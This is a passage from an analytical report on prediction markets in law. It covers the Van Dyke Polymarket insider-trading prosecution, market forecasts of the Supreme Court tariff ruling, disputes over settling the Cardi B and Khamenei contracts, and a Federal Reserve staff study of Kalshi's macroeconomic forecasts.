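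*Polymarket Insider Trading and Federal Wire Fraud*, a commentary on the indictment by the Texas defence lawyer Lowe, traces the theory to two Supreme Court cases. *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) concerned a Wall Street Journal reporter who leaked the contents of his column before publication. *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) concerned a lawyer who traded on a takeover that his firm's client was planning. The CFTC has a similar rule for commodities, and in March 2026 it reminded exchanges that the rule covers trading on confidential information in breach of an existing duty (DLA Piper, 2026).

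Trading on better information than others have is legal in itself. A person who lives near an air base and counts the planes taking off may bet on what she sees, and a farmer may sell wheat futures knowing that his own crop has failed. The prosecution therefore has to prove where the information came from and what Van Dyke had promised, and neither the price nor the ledger contains that.

Two of the counts use a more specific law, known as the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which traders fight over a stolen crop report. It bars federal employees from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade futures, options or swaps, and bars anyone from trading on information stolen from the government. Neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had brought an insider-trading charge under these provisions before, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce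 Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026).

All three Commodity Exchange Act counts require the contract to be a swap, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether sports contracts are swaps. Van Dyke's lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that his contracts were not swaps, but the judge refused, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the question was left for trial. The government has a better argument here than Kalshi has on football, because the CFTC cites the possible effects of Maduro's removal on oil prices, Venezuelan bonds and the country's currency, which look like the inherent economic connection that the Ninth Circuit required.

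The wire fraud count doesn't require a swap, but it has a different weakness. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and Lowe argues that military secrets are not the government's property in that sense. The federal appeals court that covers Manhattan accepted a related argument in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), about a health agency's confidential plans for what it would pay for treatments. The nondisclosure agreement calls the information "the property of the Government", which may help the prosecution, but the agreement's wording doesn't determine what counts as property under the statute.

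### Luck, skill and rumour

A bettor who buys at 7.4 cents with no special knowledge should win about once in 13 tries. Suppose 1,000 honest people a year each stake a large sum on contracts at that price. About 74 of them will win, and each will look suspicious in the trading records. Nobody investigates the 926 who lost. If ten insiders also bet and all of them win, only 10 of the 84 winners (12%) are insiders. The $400,000 profit is therefore poor evidence of inside knowledge by itself.

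The number of bets adds little to the evidence of inside knowledge. ABC News counts 13 purchases, but they were all bets on American action against Maduro in the same month, and one raid made them profitable. Winning them all by luck would be closer to making one lucky guess than 13. The wallet also has no earlier trades, so the trader can't answer the charge by pointing to a record of skill.

Unlike the other 74, Van Dyke allegedly helped plan the event he bet on, which hardly any honest winner would have done. The wording of the Eddie Murphy rule punishes using the information, not merely having it, so his lawyers need to argue that the soldier knew of the plan but put it out of his mind and bet because of what he had read in the news.

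The timing makes this alternative hard to believe. He opened the account 18 days after signing the agreement and bought about 59% of his main position in his last 90 minutes of buying, hours before the raid. The price had been drifting down since late December, which might have led an honest believer to buy more, but that does not fully explain why the largest purchases came that evening, with four weeks left on the contract.

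The evidence about his state of mind points both ways. In November he saved a screenshot of an AI system's answer that special forces hold many files the public cannot see, which any soldier would know. On 6 January he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email, and moved his cryptocurrency account to an address not in his name. The press was already writing about the trades, so he might have done this only because he feared embarrassment. But he had created the new address on 14 December, before he placed any of the bets, which is harder to explain as panic. However, he had also spent three days pressing a regulated exchange to let him in, which someone planning a fraud does not usually do.

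His lawyers also say that the army's policy on prediction markets was unclear and that service members did not widely regard such betting as improper. Prosecutors asked the judge to limit evidence of other people's bets unless Van Dyke knew of them at the time. Their reasoning is sound, because bets he had never heard of could not have shaped what he thought was allowed. According to Lee (2026), in *Extra*, Geragos also alleged in his opening that somebody had forged a signed compliance document, which spells his client's name "Vandyke" and refers to Camp Liberty before that name existed. If the jury agrees, it could also doubt the other paperwork used to establish the duty of confidentiality.

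The ledger is very strong proof of the purchases, but it cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt what Van Dyke had learned by 10 p.m. on 2 January. To decide that, the jury will need evidence from the army and Van Dyke's own explanation of why he bought so much that night. Geragos has said that Van Dyke will testify.

### Allegations and findings elsewhere

The CFTC's suit over the same trades is its first insider-trading case involving event contracts. The agency has to prove its claims only on the balance of probabilities, so it could win even if the jury in the criminal case acquits Van Dyke. His lawyers dispute in both cases that the contracts were swaps, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC's First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*.

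The case against the Google engineer who allegedly traded on unreleased search rankings is also only an accusation. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) predicted that the fraud theories used against a soldier would extend to confidential company information, as they do in this case. DLA Piper notes that Kalshi had handled two earlier incidents through its own disciplinary process. Such decisions may be good evidence that an exchange's monitoring works, but no court has tested the proof behind them.

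## Forecasting a court's ruling: the market on the tariff case

Traders betting on a Supreme Court case can study briefs, earlier judgments and an oral argument that anyone can listen to, whereas honest traders betting on a secret raid have almost nothing to study. The prediction market on *Learning Resources v Trump*, the challenge to President Trump's tariffs, drew more than $10 million in bets, making it the largest on a court ruling up to then.

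Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. The lower courts had ruled against him. On 2 September 2025 Polymarket and Kalshi each opened a contract on whether the Supreme Court would rule in his favour, with its own rules for what counted as a win.

| Date | What happened | Government's chance |
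|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Each side filed its brief (19 September and 20 October) | 40–50% on Polymarket, with dips into the 30s on Kalshi |
| 5 November, morning | Argument was about to start | About 40% |
| 5 November, during the government's argument | The justices questioned its lawyer | Low of 18% |
| After the argument | | About 25% on both exchanges |
| Early 2026 | The Court had still not ruled | Up to the mid-30s, then down again |
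| February 2026 | The government lost | |

The briefs barely moved the price. This would happen in an efficient market if the briefs held no surprises, since everyone knew which side each party was on and roughly what it would argue. It would also happen if few traders read the briefs, and we cannot tell from the price which explanation is right.

The oral argument was different because the justices' questions were the first public sign of what they thought. Research on forecasting supports the traders' interest in it. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained one forecasting model with argument transcripts and another without them, and the one with transcripts made noticeably better forecasts. The transcripts helped a great deal with Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and hardly at all with Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

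The fall to 18% could mean that the government's lawyer, Solicitor General John Sauer, argued badly, or that he argued well before justices who had already made up their minds. Some news outlets took it as proof that he had argued badly. The recovery to 25% could mean that traders had overreacted, or that the challengers' lawyer had a harder time than they expected.

The justices normally take a tentative vote within days of an argument, so a small group of people probably knew by mid-November that the government was losing. Yet the price rose by about ten points in early 2026, away from the eventual outcome, as outsiders tried to work out what the delay meant. Nobody with inside knowledge can have been selling heavily, and the price reflected only the public's guesses.

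### What one correct forecast shows

The government lost, as a 25-cent price had suggested it would. But a party with a 40% chance also loses most of the time, so the loss is only weak evidence that 25% was the right figure. Suppose a judge thinks beforehand that 25% and 40% are equally likely to be right. A loss is 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25 times as likely if the right figure is 25%, so the ruling should raise her probability for that figure only from 50% to about 56%.

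In an earlier case, traders favored the wrong outcome. In June 2012 traders on Intrade, an Irish exchange that closed the following year, put the chance at about 75% that the Court would strike down the requirement to buy health insurance in President Obama's health-care law. The Court upheld the requirement, and Vaughan Williams (2015) used the ruling to test forecasting methods. A perfectly calibrated market would produce both this result and the tariff result, because outcomes priced at 25 cents should happen one time in four. Neither result alone shows whether the market's price was accurate.

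Only a long series of rulings can test calibration. An expert needs about 75 contracts priced at 25 cents to tell whether they pay out 25% or 35% of the time. With that many, the standard error is five percentage points, so a ten-point error is just detectable. The Court decides around 60 argued cases a year. If every case had an actively traded contract and a fifth of the prices were near 25 cents, the test would take more than six years, and some of the justices might have left by then.

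Nobody appears to have published a study of how accurate prediction markets are on court rulings. *The knowability of the future* found good calibration across about a million resolved contracts of all kinds, but calibration could still be poor in a single category. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices on political questions are too close to 50%. If prices on legal questions have the same bias, the government's real chance after the argument was somewhat below 25%.

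### Tiresias and FantasySCOTUS

Lawyers wanted such a record long before the exchanges took an interest. Cherry and Rogers (2006), in *Tiresias and the Justices*, proposed a market on Supreme Court cases. Forecasts at the time came mostly from newspaper commentary, which nobody scored, and from political-science models that relied heavily on the justices' ideology. Cherry and Rogers wanted to pool the knowledge of professors, Supreme Court lawyers, students and journalists and reward those who were right. They compared the crowd to a law school class, in which no student spots every issue in an exam question but the class as a whole does.

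They also suggested running several designs side by side, including tradable contracts and an online poll with other rewards, to see which made the best forecasts, but nobody built Tiresias.

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman started FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which players earn points by predicting each justice's vote. It has no buyers, sellers or prices, so it is closer to a poll than to a market. In its first term, members made more than 11,000 predictions on 81 cases, and the most active players got nearly 65% of the cases right.

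In a typical term, someone who always picked the petitioner, the side that asked the Court to hear the case, would have been as accurate as the league's most active players. The Court rules for the petitioner about 66% of the time, according to Feldman, who studies the Court's statistics.

The league's published abstract, quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court and the Wisdom of Crowds*, gives a higher figure of over 75% for its "top-ranked experts". If the ranking used the same term's results, much of the difference could be luck. If 100 players each had a 65% chance of getting any case right and guessed independently, the best of them would typically score about 78% over 81 cases.

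The players were probably less independent than that. Blackman (2011), in *My New Article*, reported a correlation between media coverage and the league's predictions. The comparison with a law school class works only if the players notice different things, and players who read the same newspapers may all miss the same issue.

Later results are better. In the term that ended in 2025, FantasySCOTUS got 76% of cases right and Stiglitz's model got 82%. With about 60 cases in a term, the model's lead amounts to three or four cases, and the FantasySCOTUS players predicted individual votes more accurately (80% to 74%). Stiglitz also reports that the model is calibrated, which matters more than its share of correct calls to anyone who wants a probability.

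A forecaster can still score well by knowing how the justices usually vote. *Predicting the Court* tested four language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the following term. Much of their accuracy on votes reflected the usual ideological line-up. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Professional political traders could easily make the same mistake.

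The tariff market did at least differ from the simple rule. The government was asking the Court to reverse its losses in the lower courts, so the 66% baseline implied that it would probably win, but traders never made it a clear favourite.

### Who can use the price

Litigants have the best reason to consult market prices. Cherry and Rogers expected most of Tiresias's value to come from settlement talks, and Blackman (2011), in *Possible Value of FantasySCOTUS for Litigators*, quotes their estimate that parties settle hundreds or thousands of disputes a year that contain an issue the Court may resolve that term. A public price gives both sides the same starting figure, and the rules of evidence don't restrict its use in a negotiation because nobody has to prove anything there.

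Selling a claim works in a similar way. Suppose an importer has paid $4 million in tariffs and wants to sell its right to a refund. It thinks that if the government loses, the chance of actually getting the money back is 60%, because the Court might strike down the tariffs without ordering refunds. On the morning of the argument, the claim is worth

0.60 × 0.60 × $4 million = $1.44 million.

After the argument, with the government's chance of winning at 25%, the importer's claim is worth 0.75 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $1.8 million. Only the first number in each calculation comes from the market. The importer's lawyers have to estimate the 60%, and an error there matters as much as an error in the price.

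The importer could also keep the claim and hedge by buying 2.4 million contracts on a government win at 25 cents each, for $600,000. The contracts would pay $2.4 million only if the government won, and the claim would be worth $2.4 million only if it lost, so the importer would end up with $1.8 million either way. But the order would equal about 6% of all the money that went into the market in five months. It would push the price up, and the new price would partly reflect the importer's wish for insurance.

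A company that only wants to plan can use the market price more freely. A retailer deciding in November whether to order spring stock at tariff-inflated prices can work with a probability that is off by ten percentage points.

Journalists can report a price as what traders think, as long as they do not present it as an explanation. A reporter who holds a contract also has a conflict of interest, since they can profit from a story. In *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets*, Sorbara (2026), the standards editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, explained that readers might otherwise assume its reporters were making money from the news they cover.

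### Whether a judge may look

For a justice deciding *Learning Resources*, the 25-cent price was a forecast of how she and her eight colleagues would vote. It contained no information about what the statute means. A trader who was sure that the law forbade the tariffs but expected five justices to uphold them should have bought Yes.

The circularity gets worse if the judge considers the market price. Suppose traders learn that a judge rules for the plaintiff whenever the contract is above 50 cents. At 51 cents the plaintiff is certain to win, so the price rises to a dollar, and at 49 cents it falls to zero. The price would forecast the ruling perfectly, but the case would depend on who had traded most heavily. A party with a billion dollars at stake could afford to trade very heavily in a $10 million market.

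Judges' ethics rules also discourage relying on market prices, though they don't mention markets. The Code of Conduct for United States Judges says judges should not be swayed by "public clamor", and it restricts what they may consider about a pending case outside the presence of the parties. A public price may not count as a communication to the judge, but a judge who relied on one without saying so would be using material that neither side had a chance to challenge.

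Circularity is less of a problem when a lower court looks at a contract on the Supreme Court, because the price is a forecast of another court's decision. Cherry and Rogers thought that Tiresias could guide lower courts. Its use would be limited because the Supreme Court has told lower courts to follow a precedent that controls their case until the justices overrule it, even if the overruling is widely expected. A trial judge hearing an importer's refund suit in November 2025 could reasonably have waited for the ruling, and would have done so whether the contract traded at 25 cents or 50.

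### Bets by judges and court staff

Judges, clerks and assistants know the outcome of a case weeks or months before the public does. *FTC to Judiciary* (2026), from the campaign group Fix the Court (FTC), noted in May that Kalshi and Polymarket users could bet on several pending Supreme Court cases and on which justice would retire next.

Trading on a secret ruling is already legally risky. The "Eddie Murphy rule" that prosecutors are using against Van Dyke has covered judges and court employees since the STOCK Act of 2012, at least if the contract is a swap. Court codes of conduct also forbid using confidential information for gain, but no single code covers everyone. The one in the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* covers most court employees, including interns and volunteers. It does not apply to judges, who have their own code, or to the Supreme Court, where the justices set the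 standards for themselves and their staff.

On 30 April 2026 the Senate barred its own members and staff from prediction markets and urged the other branches to adopt similar rules. The next day Fix the Court (2026) asked the judiciary to do so, citing recent leaks from the courts to the press. Two House Democrats, Raskin and Johnson (2026), made a similar request in July.

The courts have mainly responded that the existing rules are enough. At a Senate hearing on 14 July, Justices Kagan and Barrett said they understood the ban on using inside information for financial gain to cover such bets already, though Kagan added that the Court would look for loopholes. Arizona's chief justice took the same position on the state's codes of conduct in a letter described in the Arizona Judicial Branch's *Arizona's Judicial Branch Its Codes of Conduct and Prediction Markets*.

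That answer leaves a gap. *Van Hollen Presses Supreme Court to Make Good on Commitment* (2026), from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office, sets out the objection he sent to the Chief Justice a week after the hearing. A clerk who bets on an election using only public information doesn't misuse confidential information, but a month later her judge may be hearing a dispute over the count. A complete ban would cover her, and it would be easier to apply because nobody would have to prove what she knew.

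No such ban for the federal courts appears to have followed. In early December two House Democrats announced a bill that would bar justices, the president and members of Congress from prediction markets (Tupikova 2026, *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*).

If clerks traded on what they knew about pending rulings, market prices would forecast those rulings better, but a lawyer who cited such a price as evidence would unknowingly be citing stolen information.

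### "Likelihood of success"

To get a preliminary injunction in a US federal court, a party must show, among other things, that it is likely to succeed on the merits. This looks like a request for a probability. If a contract on the party winning the lawsuit trades at 70 cents, its lawyer might argue that the judge should consider the price, particularly since Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

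The best answer is that the judge is making a provisional legal judgment, reading the statute and the early evidence to decide whether the claim looks sound. Federal procedure requires her to state the findings and conclusions behind her decision, and an appeals court reviews her reading of the law afresh. If she cited only a market price of 70, the appeals court would have no legal reasoning to review. Stiglitz raises the same worry about accurate forecasting in general. He thinks it could displace judicial reasoning and encourage people to settle claims that look weak today, leaving courts fewer chances to change the law.

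The price also measures the chance that the contract pays out, not the strength of the plaintiff's claim. A 70-cent price on the plaintiff winning includes the chance that the defendant gives up or that the case goes to a sympathetic judge on appeal. It leaves out sound claims that end in a settlement, if the contract does not count a settlement as a win. The judge's decision on the injunction would also move the price more than any other news, so she would be consulting a forecast of her own decision.

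Other parts of the injunction test depend on outside events, and a market price could properly help a judge assess them. The party seeking the injunction must also show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without one. If that harm depends on whether a regulator will approve a rival's product before trial, the price of a contract on the approval forecasts a fact, and the judge can weigh it against other evidence.

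The hardest case is a request to put a judgment on hold while the loser asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. The usual test requires a reasonable probability that four justices will vote to take the case and a fair prospect that five will reverse. An appeals judge applying it has to predict other judges' votes, as the traders do. Relying on the price is not circular there, and the objection that she must reach her own view of the law is much weaker. She would still have to explain her prediction, and without a track record for contracts on the Court's rulings, she would have little reason to prefer the price to her own reading of the justices' past votes.

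## When the contract and the event differ: disputed settlements

A prediction-market price estimates the chance that a contract will pay, which can differ from what a court usually wants to know, the chance that an event will happen. A contract's terms are written in advance and later applied to decide who gets paid, a step called settlement. In the tariff case, Kalshi and Polymarket each wrote their own definition of a government win, so each exchange's price was a forecast of whether the outcome would meet its own definition.

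### Who decides what happened

Kalshi settles its own contracts. The written terms name the question, the deadline and the sources that count. Kalshi's *PERFORM*, which covers contracts on whether an artist will perform at an event, ranks the event's organisers as the top source, followed by the official broadcaster, the artist's representatives and a long list of magazines and news organisations. The result is whatever the source has documented when the contract expires. The terms of a related contract let Kalshi start a review before paying, "at its sole discretion". If staff cannot establish the result, Kalshi divides the money between the two sides as it thinks fair, under a rule it added in a filing with the CFTC.

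Polymarket's international platform uses UMA, a separate blockchain project, to settle markets. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a short period, usually a couple of hours, the answer stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, with more votes for larger holders. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward and the rest lose a little, so each has a reason to guess how the others will vote.

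In March 2025 the token holders settled a contract on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine as Yes, although the two countries had not yet signed one. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket conceded that the result had gone against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

A trader who still objects can complain to the CFTC or sue, but the exchange's customer agreement may require arbitration. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) advises exchanges to adopt arbitration clauses, and Kalshi has planned to invoke one against class actions over its sports contracts. Arbitrators usually decide in private, so public rulings on what these contracts mean may remain rare.

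### Did Cardi B perform?

The rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. She danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Trading in contracts on who would perform had reached about $57 million, $47.3 million of it on Kalshi and the rest on Polymarket. That total covered every artist on the list, though Adams ties all of it to Cardi B. Front Office Sports (2026) reports that contracts on her accounted for a little over $5 million on Polymarket, and that Kalshi would not give its figure.

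Kalshi's terms supported both sides of the dispute. Its full rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". But a clarification dated 5 February, which the broker Robinhood displayed on its page *Who will perform at the Big Game?*, required an artist to appear on stage or in the broadcast, and to be either a scheduled performer or a guest in someone else's set. Cardi B met these requirements, though that was not necessarily enough. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether she had been singing along.

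Kalshi suspended trading and said it was invoking Rule 6.3(c), according to Event Horizon, a newsletter on prediction markets. It settled at the last price before the pause, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. A trader who had paid 60 cents for Yes lost 34 cents, and whoever had paid 40 cents for the matching No gained 34 cents, although Kalshi had not decided that No was right. On Polymarket, some traders disputed the proposed answer of Yes, but Adams gives Yes as the result.

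Millions of people had already seen Cardi B appear in the show, so the 26-cent price reflected traders' guesses about how Kalshi would interpret "perform". Before the show, the price also reflected uncertainty about whether she would appear. If traders thought there was a 60% chance that she would appear and a 50% chance that her appearance would count, the contract was worth 30 cents, half the chance that she would appear.

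CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* describes a Yes holder who complained to the CFTC, seeking about $3,700. At a shortfall of 74 cents a contract, that would mean about 5,000 contracts. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute, noting that exchanges run under their own rulebooks, which it does not write.

### The exception for death

Kalshi opened "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" on 8 January 2026, with separate contracts for several deadlines, including 1 March and 1 April. On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. Two Californian traders, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, sued Kalshi five days later. Many of the public details come from their *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), which is one side's account.

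According to the summary on Kalshi's market page, the contract "resolves to yes" if "Ali Khamenei leaves office before March 1, 2026". Under an exception in the full terms, Kalshi would set the payouts "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)" if the leader "leaves solely because they have died". Kalshi paused trading at 2:59 p.m. New York time on the day of the strikes and applied the exception that night. By then, trading volume had reached about $54 million.

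Itay Golan, a New York trader who brought a second suit, had bought 1,436 Yes contracts with the April deadline for $574.75. In the *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), he says that Kalshi paid him 29 cents each, or $416.44, when an ordinary Yes settlement would have paid $1,436. He also objects that Kalshi told him the price before the death was 2 cents. That was most likely the price of the March contract, which had only a day left. If so, Kalshi's figures were consistent, but it explained them badly.

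The exception changes what the price means, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let a be the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and d the chance that he dies in office before it. If he dies, the contract pays roughly its own price p just beforehand. A buyer therefore breaks even when

p = a + d × p, or p = a ÷ (1 − d).

Suppose a is 5% and d is 20%. The contract is then worth 6.25 cents, although the chance that the leader will be out of office is 25%. A trader who had read only the summary would have paid up to 25 cents, so the market price depended partly on how many traders had read the full terms.

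Gliksman says he bought the March contract at about 6 cents at 2:51 p.m., when reports of the death were already circulating. The sellers had presumably read the exception or doubted the reports. Either way, the price did not measure the chance that Khamenei was gone. Kalshi itself encouraged people to read its prices that way when it announced on X that day that the "odds" of his being out had surged to 68%.

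The plaintiffs argue that an ordinary customer would take "leaves office" to include dying in office, and that Kalshi added a prominent warning only after the strikes had begun. *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* (Chepkova, 2026) reports Kalshi's reply that the exception for death was in the terms from the start, on the market page and in its CFTC filings. Kalshi also says it does not offer markets that settle on death. It refunded fees and covered some losses.

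Kalshi probably has the better argument about what the contract meant, since courts normally read a summary together with the full terms and prefer the more specific clause. The traders' consumer-protection claims look stronger, because they depend on what the page led customers to believe. Kalshi told users in an email that many of them "did not have a full understanding of the rules".

The 71 cents a contract that Golan did not receive went to whoever held the matching No contracts, which weakens the traders' claim that Kalshi was avoiding its debts. Kalshi would have gained directly only if its own trading affiliate, which both suits also name as a defendant, held No contracts.

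*CATrends*, Truth in Advertising's list of class actions, shows both suits as pending. Its latest Kalshi entries date from April 2026. No court appears to have ruled on the exception.

Polymarket's equivalent market closed with much less controversy, according to DL News. Kalshi responded to the complaints by extending the exception into a general rule on death, which it filed with the CFTC a few days after the strikes, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The rule covers any contract whose main subject is a person, and Kalshi's decisions under it are final, according to Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*.

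According to the law firm Cahill, the rule the CFTC proposed in 2026 would also require contracts on whether a leader will be "out of office" to exclude unlawful removal, so that nobody could use them to bet on assassination. The judges in *Gilbert v Sykes* had the same worry about Napoleon in 1812. The policy is sensible, but it makes the price less useful in court. If an oil company's insurance covers any change of government, including coups, the price of a contract that excludes coups will understate the risk.

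Some subjects are much more prone to these problems than others. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) scored how easily outsiders could word and settle questions on African and Latin American topics, on a scale from 0 to 4. Sports averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, foreign policy 1.36, and war and security 0.67. Among contracts that exchanges did list, the ones that were harder to settle tended to attract more money, so heavy trading does not show that a contract has clear terms.

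### The same question at two prices

A lawyer may find two contracts at different prices on what looks like the same event. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) collected 102,275 non-sport events from ten platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. Software picked out the 20 most similar listings for each event, and a language model compared the terms. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform.

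Prices could also be compared for seven of the platforms. Even among the most heavily traded matches, they typically differed by 2–4% after allowing for trading costs.

Such a gap can persist even though traders could profit by closing it. If Yes costs 40 cents on one exchange and No costs 57 cents on another, buying both costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whatever happens. But the two contracts do not cancel out, so the trader's money is stuck on both exchanges until settlement, perhaps for months, and a three-cent profit may not justify that.

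The trader also has to be sure the contracts' terms match. Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses LaGuardia Airport. Suppose she buys Yes on 90 degrees at Central Park and No on 90 degrees at LaGuardia. If the park reaches 89 and the airport 91, she loses both bets. The researchers' software wrongly treated these two contracts as equivalent, and so did the person checking its output.

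A gap of two to four points will rarely decide a case, but it lets each side cite the exchange whose price favors it. An expert who reports only one price should expect to be asked about the other in cross-examination. If the contract terms are the same, she can report both prices and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

### Using a settlement to prove the event

Suppose a supply agreement ends if annual inflation passes 3%, and one party offers proof that a Kalshi contract on that question paid Yes. The settlement is some evidence that inflation passed 3%, since Kalshi's staff had to check the figure. But they checked it in a government release that the court can read for itself, so the settlement adds only a second-hand account from staff nobody has questioned.

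A settlement can also be correct under the contract's terms and wrong about the event. Kalshi's terms for performances disregard revisions made after expiry. Under the same clause, a job-growth contract could pay Yes on a first estimate that the government later cuts. For the 2026 World Cup final's halftime show, Kalshi tightened its definition of performing to require singing, rapping, playing an instrument, DJ-ing or conducting. Yet the contract could settle on an announcement alone, and the result would stand if the artist later withdrew, so a Yes would not prove that the artist performed.

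Settlements are least reliable when an event is hard to classify, and those are the events the parties are more likely to be arguing over. Exchanges will probably point out that they settle nearly all their contracts without complaint, but most of those contracts are on easy questions, such as who won a match, which hardly anyone would need a settlement to prove. On Polymarket, anonymous voters may also decide the answer, and some of them may hold the contract. In 1777 a jury also had to decide who got paid on a bet, and it probably erred in declaring the Chevalier d'Eon a woman.

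A settlement is good evidence of what the exchange decided, which matters if a trader sues for payment or a tax authority wants to know when a gain arose. Two companies could also agree that their contract will follow Kalshi's settlement. The settlement would then bind them because they had agreed to it, much as an arbitrator's decision would.

### What to quote with the price

Besides the exchange, the time and the kind of price, a citation needs four things from the contract's terms.

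1. The question, in the words of the full terms. The summary of the Khamenei contract left out the clause that decided the payouts.
2. The settlement source. "New York" could mean a park or an airport.
3. The deadline. On 18 February, Risch paid 10 cents for Khamenei to be out before 1 March and 28 cents for him to be out before 1 April.
4. The exceptions, including any general rule that the exchange applies to all its contracts.

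For the merger with a 40% chance of closing, the lawyer might write: "At 4 p.m. New York time on 3 March 2026, the bid was 38 cents and the ask 42 on Kalshi's contract 'Will A and B complete their merger?' It pays $1 if either company reports completion in a securities filing by 31 December 2026. If a court order is still holding up the deal on that date, Kalshi sets the payout." If her client's bonus depended on a merger by 30 June, the judge could see that the price also included the chance of a merger in the six months after that date.

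## Prices as official forecasts: the Federal Reserve study and proposals for regulators

A contract on next month's inflation rate avoids most of the problems with the Cardi B and Khamenei contracts, because the government publishes one figure on a fixed date and the contract pays according to that figure. Prices of such contracts should therefore be the strongest candidates for use as official forecasts.

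### The Federal Reserve staff paper

In February 2026 an economist at the Federal Reserve Board and two academics published a test of this idea, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026). They turned Kalshi's trades since 2022 into daily forecasts of inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

Kalshi lists several contracts on each figure, each with a different threshold, and subtracting the prices of neighbouring contracts gives the chance of each outcome. In July 2025, for example, the contract on the rate being above 4% after the December meeting last traded at 40 cents, and the one on its being above 4.25% at 22 cents. The difference gives an 18% chance that the top of the Fed's target range would be 4.25%. If a contract had not traded that day, the researchers used its last price. They also tried the midpoint between bid and ask, but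 the errors were much larger, probably because spreads on unlikely outcomes are so wide.

They then compared the forecasts with those professionals already use: the Bloomberg consensus of economists for inflation and unemployment, and federal funds futures for the interest rate. The table gives the average size of the error on the day of the announcement, in percentage points. The mean, median and mode are the average, middle and most likely values in Kalshi's distribution.

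| Figure | Professional benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi did better on headline inflation, but by less than two hundredths of a percentage point, and forecasters usually round that statistic to the nearest tenth. The statistical evidence for the lead is also weak. The paper reports 18 comparisons with the Bloomberg consensus (three figures, three Kalshi forecasts and two ways of measuring error). Three of them favoured Kalshi at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two. The results suggest that Kalshi matched the professional forecasters.

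The zeros in the bottom row attracted more attention. On the day before every Fed meeting since 2022, the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely was the one that happened. There have been only about 30 such meetings, and a method that failed one time in ten would still get them all right about 4% of the time. The Fed also usually signals its decisions in advance. The gap between Kalshi and the futures market comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut and Kalshi's prices correctly favoured the half point.

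The most useful finding for a lawyer is probably that, roughly 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi did about as well as the New York Fed's survey of market professionals. The survey comes out about every six weeks and the Bloomberg consensus only shortly before each release, while Kalshi's prices change whenever somebody trades. If a contract dispute depends on what people expected on a particular day between two surveys, Kalshi's prices may be the only record.

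The researchers also tested whether outcomes matched the full range of probabilities implied by prices. If prices gave a 10% chance of inflation below some level, inflation should have come in below it about 10% of the time. Low inflation and low unemployment both happened a little more often than prices implied. The likely reason is a risk premium, since people pay slightly more than the expected payout for a contract that pays out in bad times, much as they do for insurance. Anyone who cites Kalshi's probability of high inflation will probably face the objection that it is slightly too high.

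Angelini began with 100 headline and 100 core inflation events on Kalshi and kept the 46 headline and 39 core events that had usable prices. The sample will stay small for years because there is only one inflation release a month.

Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) overstated the Fed paper's authority. According to its cover, the paper is preliminary material that does not imply the agreement of the Board or of other staff, and anyone citing it in print should clear the reference with its authors. A brief that attributes the paper's conclusions to the Federal Reserve would be wrong.

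### What a 5-cent price is worth

Economic contracts are a small part of Kalshi. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) examined every contract on the exchange from 2021 to April 2025 that stayed open for at least a day and drew at least $1,000 in trading. This came to 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. The study is usually described as covering more than 300,000 contracts, but that figure counts prices, because the researchers recorded each contract's price on up to 11 days and counted both the Yes and the No side.

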